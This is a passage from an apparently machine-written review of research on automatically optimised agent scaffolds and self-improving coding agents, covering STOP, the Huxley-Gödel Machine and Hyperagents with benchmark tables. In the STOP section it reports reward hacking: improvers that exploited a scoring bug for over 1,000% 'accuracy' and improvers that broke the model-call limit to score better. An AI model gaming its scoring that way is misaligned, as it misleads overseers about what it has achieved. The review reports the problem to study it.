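GPT 5.5 High gained the fewest points, but it had the least room to improve. The scaffold removed a larger share of GPT 5.5 High's failures than of Gemini 3.0 Flash's, so these figures don't show that stronger models benefit less. On the hardest problems, GPT 5.5 High rose from 50.0% to 75.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 7.7% to 58.3%.

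These are a company's figures about its own product. Poetiq took scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard where they existed and ran the other evaluations itself. All the results come from the benchmark the scaffold was built for, so they show transfer between models but not between tasks. Some of the gain may also reflect extra computation, since the scaffold calls the model several times per problem. A comparison at equal cost would show how much of the gain comes from that.

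### Scaffolds that help other models, and some that harm them

Other groups have found similar transfer. *MemoHarness* (2026) describes a scaffold that its developers found by searching with GPT-5.3-Codex and then gave to six more models from four families. All six improved on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Gains ranged from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5, with an average of 9.8. The developers treat this as evidence, but not proof, that the changes do more than suit the quirks of one model.

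The part of a scaffold that works with other models can be very short. In *Building the Harness Automatically*, Heldt (2026) had an agent practise writing programs that look for the best input to an unknown function in a limited number of tries. The agent then condensed what it had learned into 197 words of advice, which helped every Gemini model Heldt tested. The advice also cut Claude Sonnet's regret (the gap between the best result it found and the best possible one) by 43% in one comparison and 49% in another.

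Some gains that transfer between models are in efficiency. *SoL-Pi* (Han, 2026) reports four scaffold changes that reduced the text passing through the model by 45% to 49% with both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, while performance stayed about the same.

However, not every automatic method produces a scaffold that transfers to other models. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tested the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 with scaffolds that three methods had optimised using Claude Opus 4.6. On a test for general assistants, Haiku scored 30.0% with the default scaffold, 35.6% with AutoSaddler's, 31.4% with GEPA's and 30.2% with Meta-Harness's.

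A scaffold built for one model can even make another worse. In the security tests of *Reinforcement Building* (2026), a scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B lowered the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B by 12.2 points. The same scaffold raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 points, because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. A scaffold built for Gemma itself added 32.2 points. So Gemma got about three quarters of that gain from the Muse-Glimmer scaffold, and the rest depended on fitting the scaffold to the model.

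*SEAGym* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) swapped evolved scaffolds among three models. The scaffold evolved with DeepSeek-V4-Flash raised GLM's score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6, and the one evolved with GPT-5.4 lowered GLM's by 7.3. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the problems each scaffold fixed. DeepSeek's runs had led to fixes for tool errors and message formats, whereas GPT-5.4's had led to stricter rules about output files and checking, and such fixes are of little use to a model that doesn't make the same mistakes.

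That explanation is plausible, but the differences are small. The test had 55 tasks, so 3.6 points is two tasks and 7.3 points is four. Before any evolution, the same DeepSeek agent solved between 21 and 23 of those tasks in four runs. GPT-5.4's two-task drop could therefore be chance, while the four-task changes are somewhat more convincing.

### From one benchmark to another

A scaffold that works with many models may still work on only one kind of task. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, built a loop to prevent this. A model proposes edits to a scaffold, as in similar systems, but a critic reads each proposal before any test and rejects those that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. The critic never lets such an edit earn the inflated score that would make it attractive. Further rules do the following:

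- limit how many edits one proposal may combine, with the limit falling over time;
- reject versions whose score falls below the best so far by more than the normal variation between runs;
- require a larger gain to justify a larger computing cost;
- mark parts that have stopped helping for removal.

Xia and colleagues ran this loop and four others on 120 legal tasks, all with Claude Opus 4.8 as the working model. They then tested the finished scaffolds on 40 new legal tasks and on three other benchmarks of professional work:

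| Method | Legal tasks used in the search | New legal tasks | Average of three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

All five methods improved on new legal tasks, so all five would have passed an ordinary held-out test. Only RRSI improved by more than a point on the other benchmarks, although it had gained the least on the tasks used in the search. When Xia and colleagues removed RRSI's special rules, the search score rose to 92.8, but the average on the other benchmarks fell to 40.3 and the agent used 57% more text per task.

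RRSI has much less evidence of transfer between models. A scaffold that the loop found with Gemini 3.5 Flash raised that model's Terminal-Bench score from 64.6% to 78.7%. The same scaffold raised the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 11.2% to 14.6%, or three more tasks out of 89. The search had also used these 89 tasks.

*RRSI* calls its loop a practical form of recursive self-improvement. The name fits the permissive definition but is premature under the stricter one, because the rules for proposing and selecting edits stay fixed and the experiments measure only how well the finished scaffold works.

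Another way to keep a gain general is to store it separately from benchmark-specific fixes. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a scaffold with one part for general methods and another for fixes for a particular benchmark. Only the general part loads on a new benchmark. Scaffolds were evolved on each of two secure-programming tests and then run on the other. On the first test, where the baseline was 42.9, Meta-Harness's scaffold scored 39.3 and Harmony Harness's scored 57.1. On the second, where the baseline was 46.7, they scored 36.7 and 70.0. A scaffold evolved directly on the second test reached 76.7, so the general part supplied most of the gain that direct evolution achieved there.

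A method for improving agents may also suit some tasks better than others. One test compared RSEA, an agent that rewrites its own strategy, skills and playbook, with six other methods on four benchmarks, using the same model throughout. No method was best on all four. RSEA solved 69.3% of the household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, against 64.6% for a plain agent, but a method that records workflows did best on tasks involving tools. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which updates its notes as it works, solved 70.7% of the ALFWorld tasks but scored only 0.14 on simulated shopping, where the plain agent scored 0.43. To avoid such drops, RSEA tests each rewrite on separate tasks and keeps the old version if the new one does worse.

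### Do stronger models need the scaffold less?

Scaffold gains would not last if each new model made them redundant. *Beyond the Model* (2026) reports some evidence for this from SWE-bench Verified, the set of software faults used to test the Darwin Gödel Machine. OpenCode, a full-featured coding scaffold, beat the minimal mini-SWE-agent by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max, but by only 2.67 points with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. Very weak models also gained little, apparently because they could not use the extra features reliably.

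Other tasks show the opposite. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before the experiment that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. This mostly held on the easiest level of GAIA, a test for general assistants. At the next level, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed its accuracy by up to 28 points. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a ten-model comparison of OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent in which one scaffold's advantage over the other shrank with stronger models on fault repair but grew on open-ended work in a code repository.

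A reasonable interpretation is that a scaffold loses value when the model can do the task without it. Stronger models reach that point sooner on easy tasks, but there are always harder tasks where a scaffold could still help. Poetiq's results fit this, since GPT 5.5 High gained 25 points on the hardest problems and only 4.3 overall.

Training can also reverse a scaffold's value. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-S*, followed a 4-billion-parameter model through training and found that some edited scaffolds that helped at first later did worse than the original. They also used scaffolds to improve the model itself. When it failed every attempt at a task with the original scaffold, they had it try again with several specialised ones and trained it on those attempts. It then performed better with the original scaffold than a model given ordinary training. In this case, the specialised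 scaffolds became less necessary because the model had learned from them, so a scaffold's redundancy can be a sign that its gain has moved from the code into the weights.

Training a model to reproduce a scaffold's results does not always capture the full gain. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) trained "student" models to match what a teacher model achieved with a scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher did worse than the teacher with its scaffold, but larger students, longer written reasoning or simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also gives a theoretical reason for the gap. Under an assumption from complexity theory, a scaffold that searches can compute things that a model limited to short reasoning cannot.

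### What transfer between models proves

Poetiq's loop may have discovered something general about using language models, and this seems right for at least some scaffolds. A quirk of Gemini 3.1 Pro would be unlikely to help models from other developers. Likewise, a quirk of one model would be unlikely to help the six models in the MemoHarness test. It is also easy to think of useful general methods, such as running a program before submitting it.

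The other reading is that the gain comes from the code, and the model is no more capable than before. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4-mini with an automatically built scaffold outscored the larger GPT-5.4 without a scaffold on all four benchmarks. Its score was almost perfect on BigToM, where the scaffold could exploit an explicit shortcut. On harder benchmarks, where the reasoning was difficult to turn into fixed code, scaffolds designed by people still did better. The robot programs of Bai and colleagues are an extreme case, because they worked at least as reliably with no model directing them as with a cheap model calling them.

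A general method for using models can be stored entirely in code, and it can help many models without changing any of them. The breadth of a gain should be judged for the agent, meaning the model and scaffold together, and a better scaffold does make the agent more capable at the tasks where the scaffold helps. How broad that gain is depends on whether it transfers to other tasks, which testing several models on one benchmark does not measure.

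Neither reading settles whether the loop got better at making improvements. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) separates a model's ability to produce useful scaffold changes from its ability to benefit from them. Poetiq's scores measure only the benefit. The Meta-System draws on lessons from its earlier work on reasoning and knowledge tests, which could have made it better at building scaffolds. To find out, Poetiq would need to have it build a scaffold for the same task with and without those lessons.

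Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, ran a comparison closer to this. They used an optimiser, a model that edits another agent's scaffold, and in some runs let it rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes as well. The models' weights stayed fixed. These are the results on new software faults:

| Optimiser | Faults repaired (%) |
|---|---|
| None (original scaffold) | 34.0 |
| Fixed | 39.2 |
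| Rewrites itself, cannot test edits first | 31.8 |
| Fixed, can test edits first | 39.8 |
| Rewrites itself, can test edits first | 41.1 |

Without tests, the optimiser wrote mistaken lessons into its own instructions, and no later version beat the original scaffold during the search. The 31.8% is therefore a second measurement of the original scaffold, and the 2.2-point gap between it and 34.0% gives an idea of the noise. With tests, self-revision added 1.2 points, which is well within that noise, and each result comes from a single run. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser needs to test its ideas before learning from them, but only slight evidence that self-revision improved the optimiser.

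### Can a new scaffold widen what a frozen model can reach?

Even if the model stays the same, a better scaffold might let it solve problems that were previously out of reach, which would matter more than solving familiar ones more reliably. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, develop this idea for coding agents that repeatedly revise their work. Let V<sub>0</sub> be the quality of the first draft, B the highest quality the agent can reach, and η<sub>t</sub> the gain in round t. Then

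η<sub>1</sub> + η<sub>2</sub> + η<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ B − V<sub>0</sub>

If the first draft scores 0.6 and the limit B is 0.9, later gains cannot total more than 0.3, so they must eventually shrink towards zero. Progress can continue only if B rises, which requires the agent to reach changes it could not reach before.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues hypothesize that rewriting the scaffold can raise B while the model stays frozen. For example, an agent that writes a script to run tests in isolation, and keeps it for later rounds, can check repairs that it previously could not. The researchers also assume that the model's weights set a ceiling that no scaffold can pass. Both readings of portability would then be partly right, since the model would limit what an agent could achieve and the scaffold would determine how much of that it reaches.

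The limit on what a model can achieve with a scaffold is hard to estimate, because a scaffold can contain any program, including specialised solvers that do things the model cannot do alone. That limit could be far above anything the model achieves today. The paper therefore argues that safety checks should follow changes to the scaffold as well as new training.

Current evidence cannot settle the hypothesis. In the paper's own tests on software faults, Claude Sonnet's average gain per round fell from 0.156 to 0.068 and then to 0.029. But tasks it had already solved counted as zero gain in later rounds, and the remaining tasks were harder. Human programmers working before AI tools also made smaller changes as a session went on, so the slowdown need not come from a fixed limit.

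The researchers therefore propose, but have not run, an experiment that keeps one model fixed and gives it four scaffolds in turn:

- S0: no tools.
- S1: the agent can run tests.
- S2: it can also search for and retrieve code.
- S3: it can write new tools during a run and keep them for later rounds.

Every version would attempt the same tasks for the same number of rounds, even after a success. Besides the gain per round, the experiment would measure coverage, the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in k attempts. Like the tests that gave Absolute Zero's models many attempts per problem, this separates which tasks the agent can solve at all from how often it solves them. A scaffold that only makes occasional successes more frequent barely changes coverage over many attempts, but if it lets the agent solve tasks it couldn't solve before, coverage levels off at a higher value.

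The hypothesis predicts higher coverage for scaffolds that extend the agent's reach, and only S3 could show a limit that rises during a run. The hypothesis would fail if coverage were the same for all four scaffolds, or if gains declined as they do with human editing, whatever tools the agent had.

One result from Harness-S offers partial support. With the small model frozen, a set of different scaffolds given one attempt each solved more tasks in total than the original scaffold did in the same number of attempts. This advantage might disappear with many more attempts, which is why the proposed experiment looks for a plateau. The same doubt applies to Poetiq's rise from 7.7% to 58.3% on the hardest problems. To resolve it, someone would have to give Gemini 3.1 Pro many attempts at those problems without the scaffold and count how many it ever solves.

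## Scoring an agent by what it improves: STOP and the Huxley-Gödel Machine

Solving more tasks with a new scaffold is still a task gain, even if the agent couldn't solve those tasks before. Two projects tried to measure the capacity to improve more directly, by scoring an agent or program on what it produces. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) scores a program by how good other programs become after it works on them, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine scores a coding agent by the success of its descendants.

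### How STOP rewrites its own improver

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started with a short program that improves other programs. This seed improver takes a program and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. A task therefore consists of a starting program s and a scoring function u. The improver's own score, its meta-utility, is the average score of the programs it returns:

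û(I) = (1/|D|) Σ<sub>(u,s)∈D</sub> u(I(u, s, L))

Here D is the set of tasks, L is the language model, and I(u, s, L) is the program that improver I returns. An improver whose programs score 60%, 70% and 80% on three tasks has a meta-utility of 70%.

The improver is itself a program, and the meta-utility is a way of scoring it, so it can work on its own code:

I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub>(û, I<sub>t−1</sub>, L)

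In each round, the current improver prompts the model for better versions of itself and returns the one with the highest meta-utility, which then runs the next round. GPT-4's rewrites included beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and develops each further, and genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate earlier attempts.

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents by how well they solve coding tasks, whereas STOP selects improvers by how well they improve programs, which is closer to the skill required for recursive self-improvement but not quite the same. Zelikman and colleagues point out that an improver can get better at the downstream tasks without getting better at optimising itself, so progress within a single run need not be steady.

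### Other tasks and other models

The loop used one puzzle, in which a program sees strings of ten bits, each with a label for whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. Some labels are wrong, and the program has to predict the correct labels for new strings. With GPT-4, the average score over five runs rose in the first three rounds on instances the loop had never used. The prompts for rewriting the improver did not include the puzzle, so GPT-4 could not write a solution into the improver's code.

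Zelikman and colleagues then took one of the better improvers, after four rounds, and gave it five other tasks without further tuning:

| Task | Starting program (%) | After the seed improver (%) | After the improved improver (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| String grid distance | 43.9 | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4 | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| 3-SAT (satisfying logical conditions) | 0 | 21.2 | 75.1 |
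| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0 | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| Parity with correct labels | 50.0 | 59.3 | 81.7 |

Both improvers started from the same programs, so the differences in results come from the improvers. The new one did better on all five tasks, though only barely on quadratic assignment. This is good transfer for an improver tuned on a single puzzle. But the tasks are all small algorithmic problems with a quick automatic score, and the results come from one improver that the researchers picked because it had done well.

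The result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs improved the score by at least 3%, and the average score got worse over the rounds. The average also got worse with Mixtral, an open-weight model, though more gradually. GPT-3.5 often proposed reasonable changes but implemented them badly. Some of its strategies, such as replacing random pieces of text, did little damage to a short solution but broke the improver's longer code.

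GPT-3.5 started ahead of GPT-4, scoring 65% on the puzzle with the seed improver against GPT-4's 61%. Zelikman and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4's more complicated programs running out of time. Anyone who had used these first scores to predict which model would be better at self-improvement would have wrongly chosen GPT-3.5.

STOP's developers do not call it full recursive self-improvement, because it refines only the scaffold that calls the language model and leaves the model itself unchanged. Earlier writers such as Good and Schmidhuber had imagined systems that could refine every part of themselves. The GPT-4 results still count as a gain in the capacity to improve, within a limited class of programs.

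Scoring an improver by its products does not prevent reward hacking. A bug in an early version of the puzzle's scoring function let the loop find programs with an "accuracy" of over 1,000%. When nothing enforced the limit on model calls, improvers that exceeded it scored better.

### From an agent's score to its descendants' scores

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) addresses the same problem for coding agents that edit themselves. Wang and colleagues questioned the assumption behind the Darwin Gödel Machine that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. They found that a high-scoring agent can have descendants that hardly improve, while a lower-scoring agent can have descendants that improve much more. They call this the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

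Their alternative is named after the biologist Julian Huxley's idea of a clade, which consists of an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade metaproductivity is the score that the best agent in its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[max<sub>a′∈C(a)</sub> U(a′)]

C(a) is the clade that starts with agent a, and U(a′) is the score of a member a′. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with exact knowledge of this quantity could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine under simplifying assumptions, such as that only the final agent's score counts and that every edit uses the same amount of the budget.

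The exact quantity is unknown while the search is still running, so HGM estimates it as the share of successes among all test results in the clade so far.

Suppose agent A scores 50% and its descendants reach 52%, while agent B scores 45% and its descendants reach 60%. A search that keeps the higher-scoring agent keeps A and loses B's descendants. To illustrate HGM's estimate, suppose each agent has two children and all six agents attempt 100 tasks each. A and its children solve 50, 48 and 52 tasks, and B and its children solve 45, 51 and 60.

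| Criterion | A | B | Keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 50% | 45% | A |
| Best descendant | 52% | 60% | B |
| Pooled results, equal testing | 150/300 = 50.0% | 156/300 = 52.0% | B |
| Pooled results, best child attempts 300 tasks | 254/500 = 50.8% | 276/500 = 55.2% | B |

The last row matters because HGM gives more tests to promising agents, which moves the pooled rate towards that of the best agent in the clade. The estimate cannot help before the agents have descendants, because each clade then contains a single agent and A leads 50% to 45% on this criterion too. The Darwin Gödel Machine would also keep B. If A and B were its only candidates and had no children, its formula would choose B about 43% of the time.

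### How the search uses the estimate

HGM makes three decisions separately:

- Edit or test? The search creates a new agent whenever N<sup>0.6</sup>, where N is the number of tests so far, is at least the number of agents. After 800 tests there are about 55 agents.
- Which agent edits itself? For every agent, the search draws a random number from a distribution centred near its clade's pooled success rate, and the agent with the highest draw makes the edit. The distribution is wide when there are few results, so a little-tested clade still has a chance. Draws become less random as the budget runs out.
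- Which agent takes the next test? The search does the same with each agent's own results.

The Darwin Gödel Machine still tests a new agent that fails its first nine tasks on the tenth, while HGM can switch to testing another agent.

### Does a coding score predict good descendants?

Wang and colleagues checked the mismatch on finished search trees. For each agent, they found the best score among its descendants and measured how well different criteria predicted it. For the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which always edits the best agent so far, the predictor was the agent's own score. For HGM it was the pooled rate, after removing the agent itself and the whole branch containing the best descendant, since otherwise the estimate would have included the answer. These are the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship:

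| Method | SWE-bench Verified, weighted | SWE-bench Verified, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a predictor accounts for. On SWE-bench Verified, with weighting, an agent's own score accounts for 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's score, and the pooled rate accounts for about 60%. Without weighting, the gap is much smaller, with the agent's own score accounting for 16% to 20% and the pooled rate for 26%. Each method also grew its own tree, so the correlations describe different sets of agents.

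### Coding results and transfer

All three methods started from the same agent and had a budget of 800 tests. HGM finished first on both benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Start (%) | SICA (%) | Darwin Gödel Machine (%) | HGM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 40.0 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 56.7 |
| Polyglot | 20.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 30.5 |

HGM's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark, which could easily be luck. The saving in computing time is clearer. HGM used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 1,231 for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and 347 on Polyglot, compared with 2,385. Some of this saving comes from running edits and tests in parallel.

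In a larger run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, HGM raised an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the finished agent on the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that are not in SWE-bench Verified. It scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a well-known human-built scaffold, with the same model. The finished agent therefore solved about 11 more tasks than the starting agent and one more than SWE-agent.

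With the stronger GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, the same scaffold scored 48.8% on those tasks. The best officially checked entry on the leaderboard, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, scored 48.3%, so the scaffold works well with a model it did not evolve with. Wang and colleagues do not report the starting agent's score with GPT-5, so we cannot tell how much the evolution helped.

### What later systems changed

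By 2026 HGM had become a standard baseline, and its successors mostly changed other parts of the loop. *Mendel Gödel Machine* kept HGM's method of choosing parents but let each edit draw on several attempts instead of one. Both systems made 24 edits and ran 200 tests with the same small Qwen model. On Polyglot, HGM improved from 50.8% to 77.9%, while its successor reached 93.2%. On SWE-bench Verified, HGM improved from 68.3% to 73.3%, while its successor reached 78.3%. These results suggest that the information an agent has when making an edit can matter more than which agent is chosen to make it.

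HGM and its successor also differed in how well their agents transferred to a harder benchmark. After evolving on Polyglot, HGM's agent scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, below the starting agent's 16.7%, while the successor's agent scored 26.7%. Both transferred better to other models. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scaffolds evolved on SWE-bench Verified raised the score on that benchmark from 45% to 70% and 75%.

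*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also kept the clade measure but let part of the scoring evolve. A code reviewer grades the coding agents' work alongside the ordinary tests, and the search tries to improve the reviewer as well. A new reviewer replaces the old one only if it is better at judging a fixed set of patches that people had accepted or rejected. The search then erases the grades that depended on the old reviewer, because they are not comparable with the new ones. On DeepSWE, another set of software tasks, the resulting coder solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the coder from an HGM-based search with fixed scoring.

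The most radical change is to stop measuring task scores during the search. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) introduced ELITE, in which an agent proposes seven improvements and implements each on a separate copy of itself. Simple checks remove copies that do not run properly. The model then reads the remaining copies' code, selects changes that fit together, and combines them in a single successor.

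Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with both older systems, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older systems used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their search, and no method used the other two benchmarks:

| Method | SWE-bench Pro (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
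| ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |
| ELITE's seven copies, keeping the one with the best score | 91.7 | 70.0 | 62.0 |

The last row comes from one run, and the three methods above it come from three runs each. Keeping the best-scoring copy produced the highest score on SWE-bench Pro, but that copy scored lower on Polyglot than the starting agent. This suggests that choosing by score partly fits the agent to the test. The older systems' large gains on SWE-bench Pro hardly transferred.

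ELITE shows that a coding agent can improve without a coding score to guide it, but it provides little evidence that the agent gets better at improving. In the run that Ren and colleagues examined most closely, the first successor raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the next four together added only five points. The later agents had less room to raise the score, so the slowdown does not show that they were worse editors either.

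### Coding scores as evidence of recursion

If an agent's coding score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform, a rising score is weak evidence that a loop has become better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50% shows that the search found better coding agents, but some of them may have been worse starting points for further improvement than the agents they outscored.

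A defender of coding scores can reply that every correlation in the table is positive and that the true relationship may be stronger than measured. An agent that solves half of all tasks can easily score 16 percentage points too high or too low on a ten-task test, and such noise weakens the measured correlation. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger model for editing than for solving the test tasks, so they did not score the agent in quite the same form that edited itself. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, HGM beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by only one task in 60 on average, which is within the variation between runs. Choosing parents by their own scores apparently works nearly as well, at least in that setting.

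The reply is a reasonable argument for using coding scores to guide a search, but a less convincing one for treating them as evidence of recursion, because a child inherits its parent's code. If a parent scores 50%, its child will probably score near 50% even if the parent is a mediocre editor, and this alone produces a positive correlation between their scores.

HGM's measure has the same weakness. If an agent C scores 58% and its best descendant scores 60%, that descendant ties with B's best, although B's line gained 15 points and C's gained only two. An agent with more descendants also has more chances of getting a high score by luck. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reduces that problem by averaging over all descendants. In its coding experiments, predicting the effect of edits in advance raised the typical average from 17.0% to 29.5%. But an average also depends on the code that the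 first agent passed on.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, prove a general version of this point. If every improver in a run works only on the code it came with, no amount of data from such runs can distinguish a better improver from code that is easier to improve. Comparing improvers on the same starting code, as was done for MetaRSI-v1, can distinguish them. Of the 26 studies in their audit that claimed a better improver, only four, including STOP, made this comparison with equal budgets. An equivalent test for HGM would have A and B each edit copies of a third agent, with the same model and number of attempts, and compare how much those copies improve.

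## Improving skill carried to a new domain: Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared old and new improvers by having each start from the same code and build agents that grade Olympiad mathematics, a task neither had worked on. The new improvers had developed while building agents that review research papers and design training for a simulated robot. The system extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, the coding agent that edits its own source code. The researchers, most of them at Meta, published the paper in March 2026 and revised it in November.

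### Why a better poet is not a better programmer

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at their tasks. Zhang and colleagues consider an agent whose task is writing poetry. It might learn to write much better poems without getting any better at changing its own program. In the toy model, the coupling between task skill and improving skill would be close to zero.

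The researchers tested the Darwin Gödel Machine outside coding, on paper review and robot training, and its median score was zero. The step that tells its agents what to change had been written by people for coding tests. After the researchers rewrote that step by hand for the new subjects, the system did well on both. The method could therefore work outside coding, but only once people had adapted it.

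Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, had made this complaint about self-improving agents in general. They said that most agents relied on loops that people had designed and fixed, and that these loops did not generalise across domains. They argued that an agent must be able to assess and adapt how it learns.

### Two agents in one editable program

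A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a task-solver and an improver. The improver edits the program, including its own code.

The task-solver and the improver both start out very simple. The task-solver calls a language model once and returns the answer. The improver can run commands and edit files, and it is given the location of earlier scores and the number of rounds left. Its instruction is to "modify any part of the codebase", so it has to identify what needs fixing. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a separate model did this.

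The archive and the rule for choosing parents closely follow those of the older system. That rule, the language model, the tasks and the scoring all stay fixed.

This design allows the improver to get better but does not directly reward that improvement. The rule for choosing parents uses only each agent's task scores and number of children, so a better improver spreads through the archive only if its descendants do well at the tasks.

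### Results on papers and robots

In the paper-review task, an agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In the robot task, it writes a reward function, a short program that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements while the robot learns. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward. In the final test, they had to write a reward for getting the robot's body as high as possible, which the robot does best by jumping.

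Each version had 100 rounds to improve at both tasks together. These are the median test scores over five runs, where 1 would be a perfect score in paper review:

| Version | Paper review | Robot test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Starting improver makes every edit | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive, always edits the latest agent | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
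| Darwin Gödel Machine, customised by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Hyperagents' lead over the customised Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant, so they roughly matched what people achieved by adapting the older system. In coding, hyperagents raised their score on the full Polyglot benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%. This gain is similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, though hyperagents had no step designed for coding.

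With a fixed improver, the system made about half of the full gain on the robot test and typically none in paper review. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding runs, the system with a fixed improver made about 60% of the gain, so editing the improver seems to matter more outside coding. But the zeros in paper review exaggerate the difference, because the starting agent failed there by giving answers in a format the scoring program could not read.

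### Measuring an improver with imp@k

To measure improving skill separately from task skill, Zhang and colleagues define improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver M starts from a task-solver A and produces up to k new versions, each of which may build on earlier ones. M itself stays fixed throughout. The measure is

imp@k = E(A\*) − E(A)

where E is the score on a held-out test and A\* is the version that did best on a separate set of validation tasks.

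Suppose that A scores 20% on the test and that M gets three attempts:

| Attempt | Validation score (%) | Test score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 33 |
| 2 | 50 | 42 |
| 3 | 45 | 46 |

The second attempt has the highest validation score, so imp@3 is 42 − 20, or 22 percentage points. The third attempt scored higher on the test, but choosing it for that reason would let luck inflate the result.

*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) cites imp@k as a precedent for separating task scores from the ability to produce better successors. It also recommends reporting such gains against the number of evaluations, the amount of text processed and the computing time, whereas imp@k counts attempts. An evolved improver can call the language model more often within each attempt, up to a time limit, so two improvers with the same k may not have used the same resources.

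### From papers and robots to mathematics

For the transfer test, the researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five runs on papers and robots. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it, reducing each gain by a factor of 0.6 per generation. For example, a hyperagent at 40% with two children at 40% and 50% and a grandchild at 60% gets

(0 + 10 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.36)/3 = 4.4 points

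Like the Huxley-Gödel Machine's measure, this one scores an agent by its descendants, but it subtracts the agent's own score, so a child that merely inherits good code adds nothing. A weak agent still has an advantage because its descendants have more room to improve.

The new task was to grade solutions to problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The agent receives the problem, a proposed solution, reference solutions and grading guidelines, and gives 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of grades that match those of human experts. The researchers had kept this subject out of the earlier runs.

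The transferred hyperagents initially scored 0.0, no better than the original starting agent. With their improvers held fixed, they reached a median imp@50 of 0.630 after 50 attempts, compared with 0.0 for the original improver. Agents from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine also got about 0.0. But those agents relied on the older system's fixed instruction step, so their failure may be due as much to that step as to the agents themselves.

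A transferred hyperagent brings along its old task-solver as well as its improver, and either could be responsible for the gain. Zhang and colleagues therefore reset one part at a time to its original code:

| What they transferred | Median imp@50 | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.000 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Task-solver only | 0.100 | 0.00–0.56 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.55–0.66 |
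| Both | 0.630 | 0.54–0.63 |

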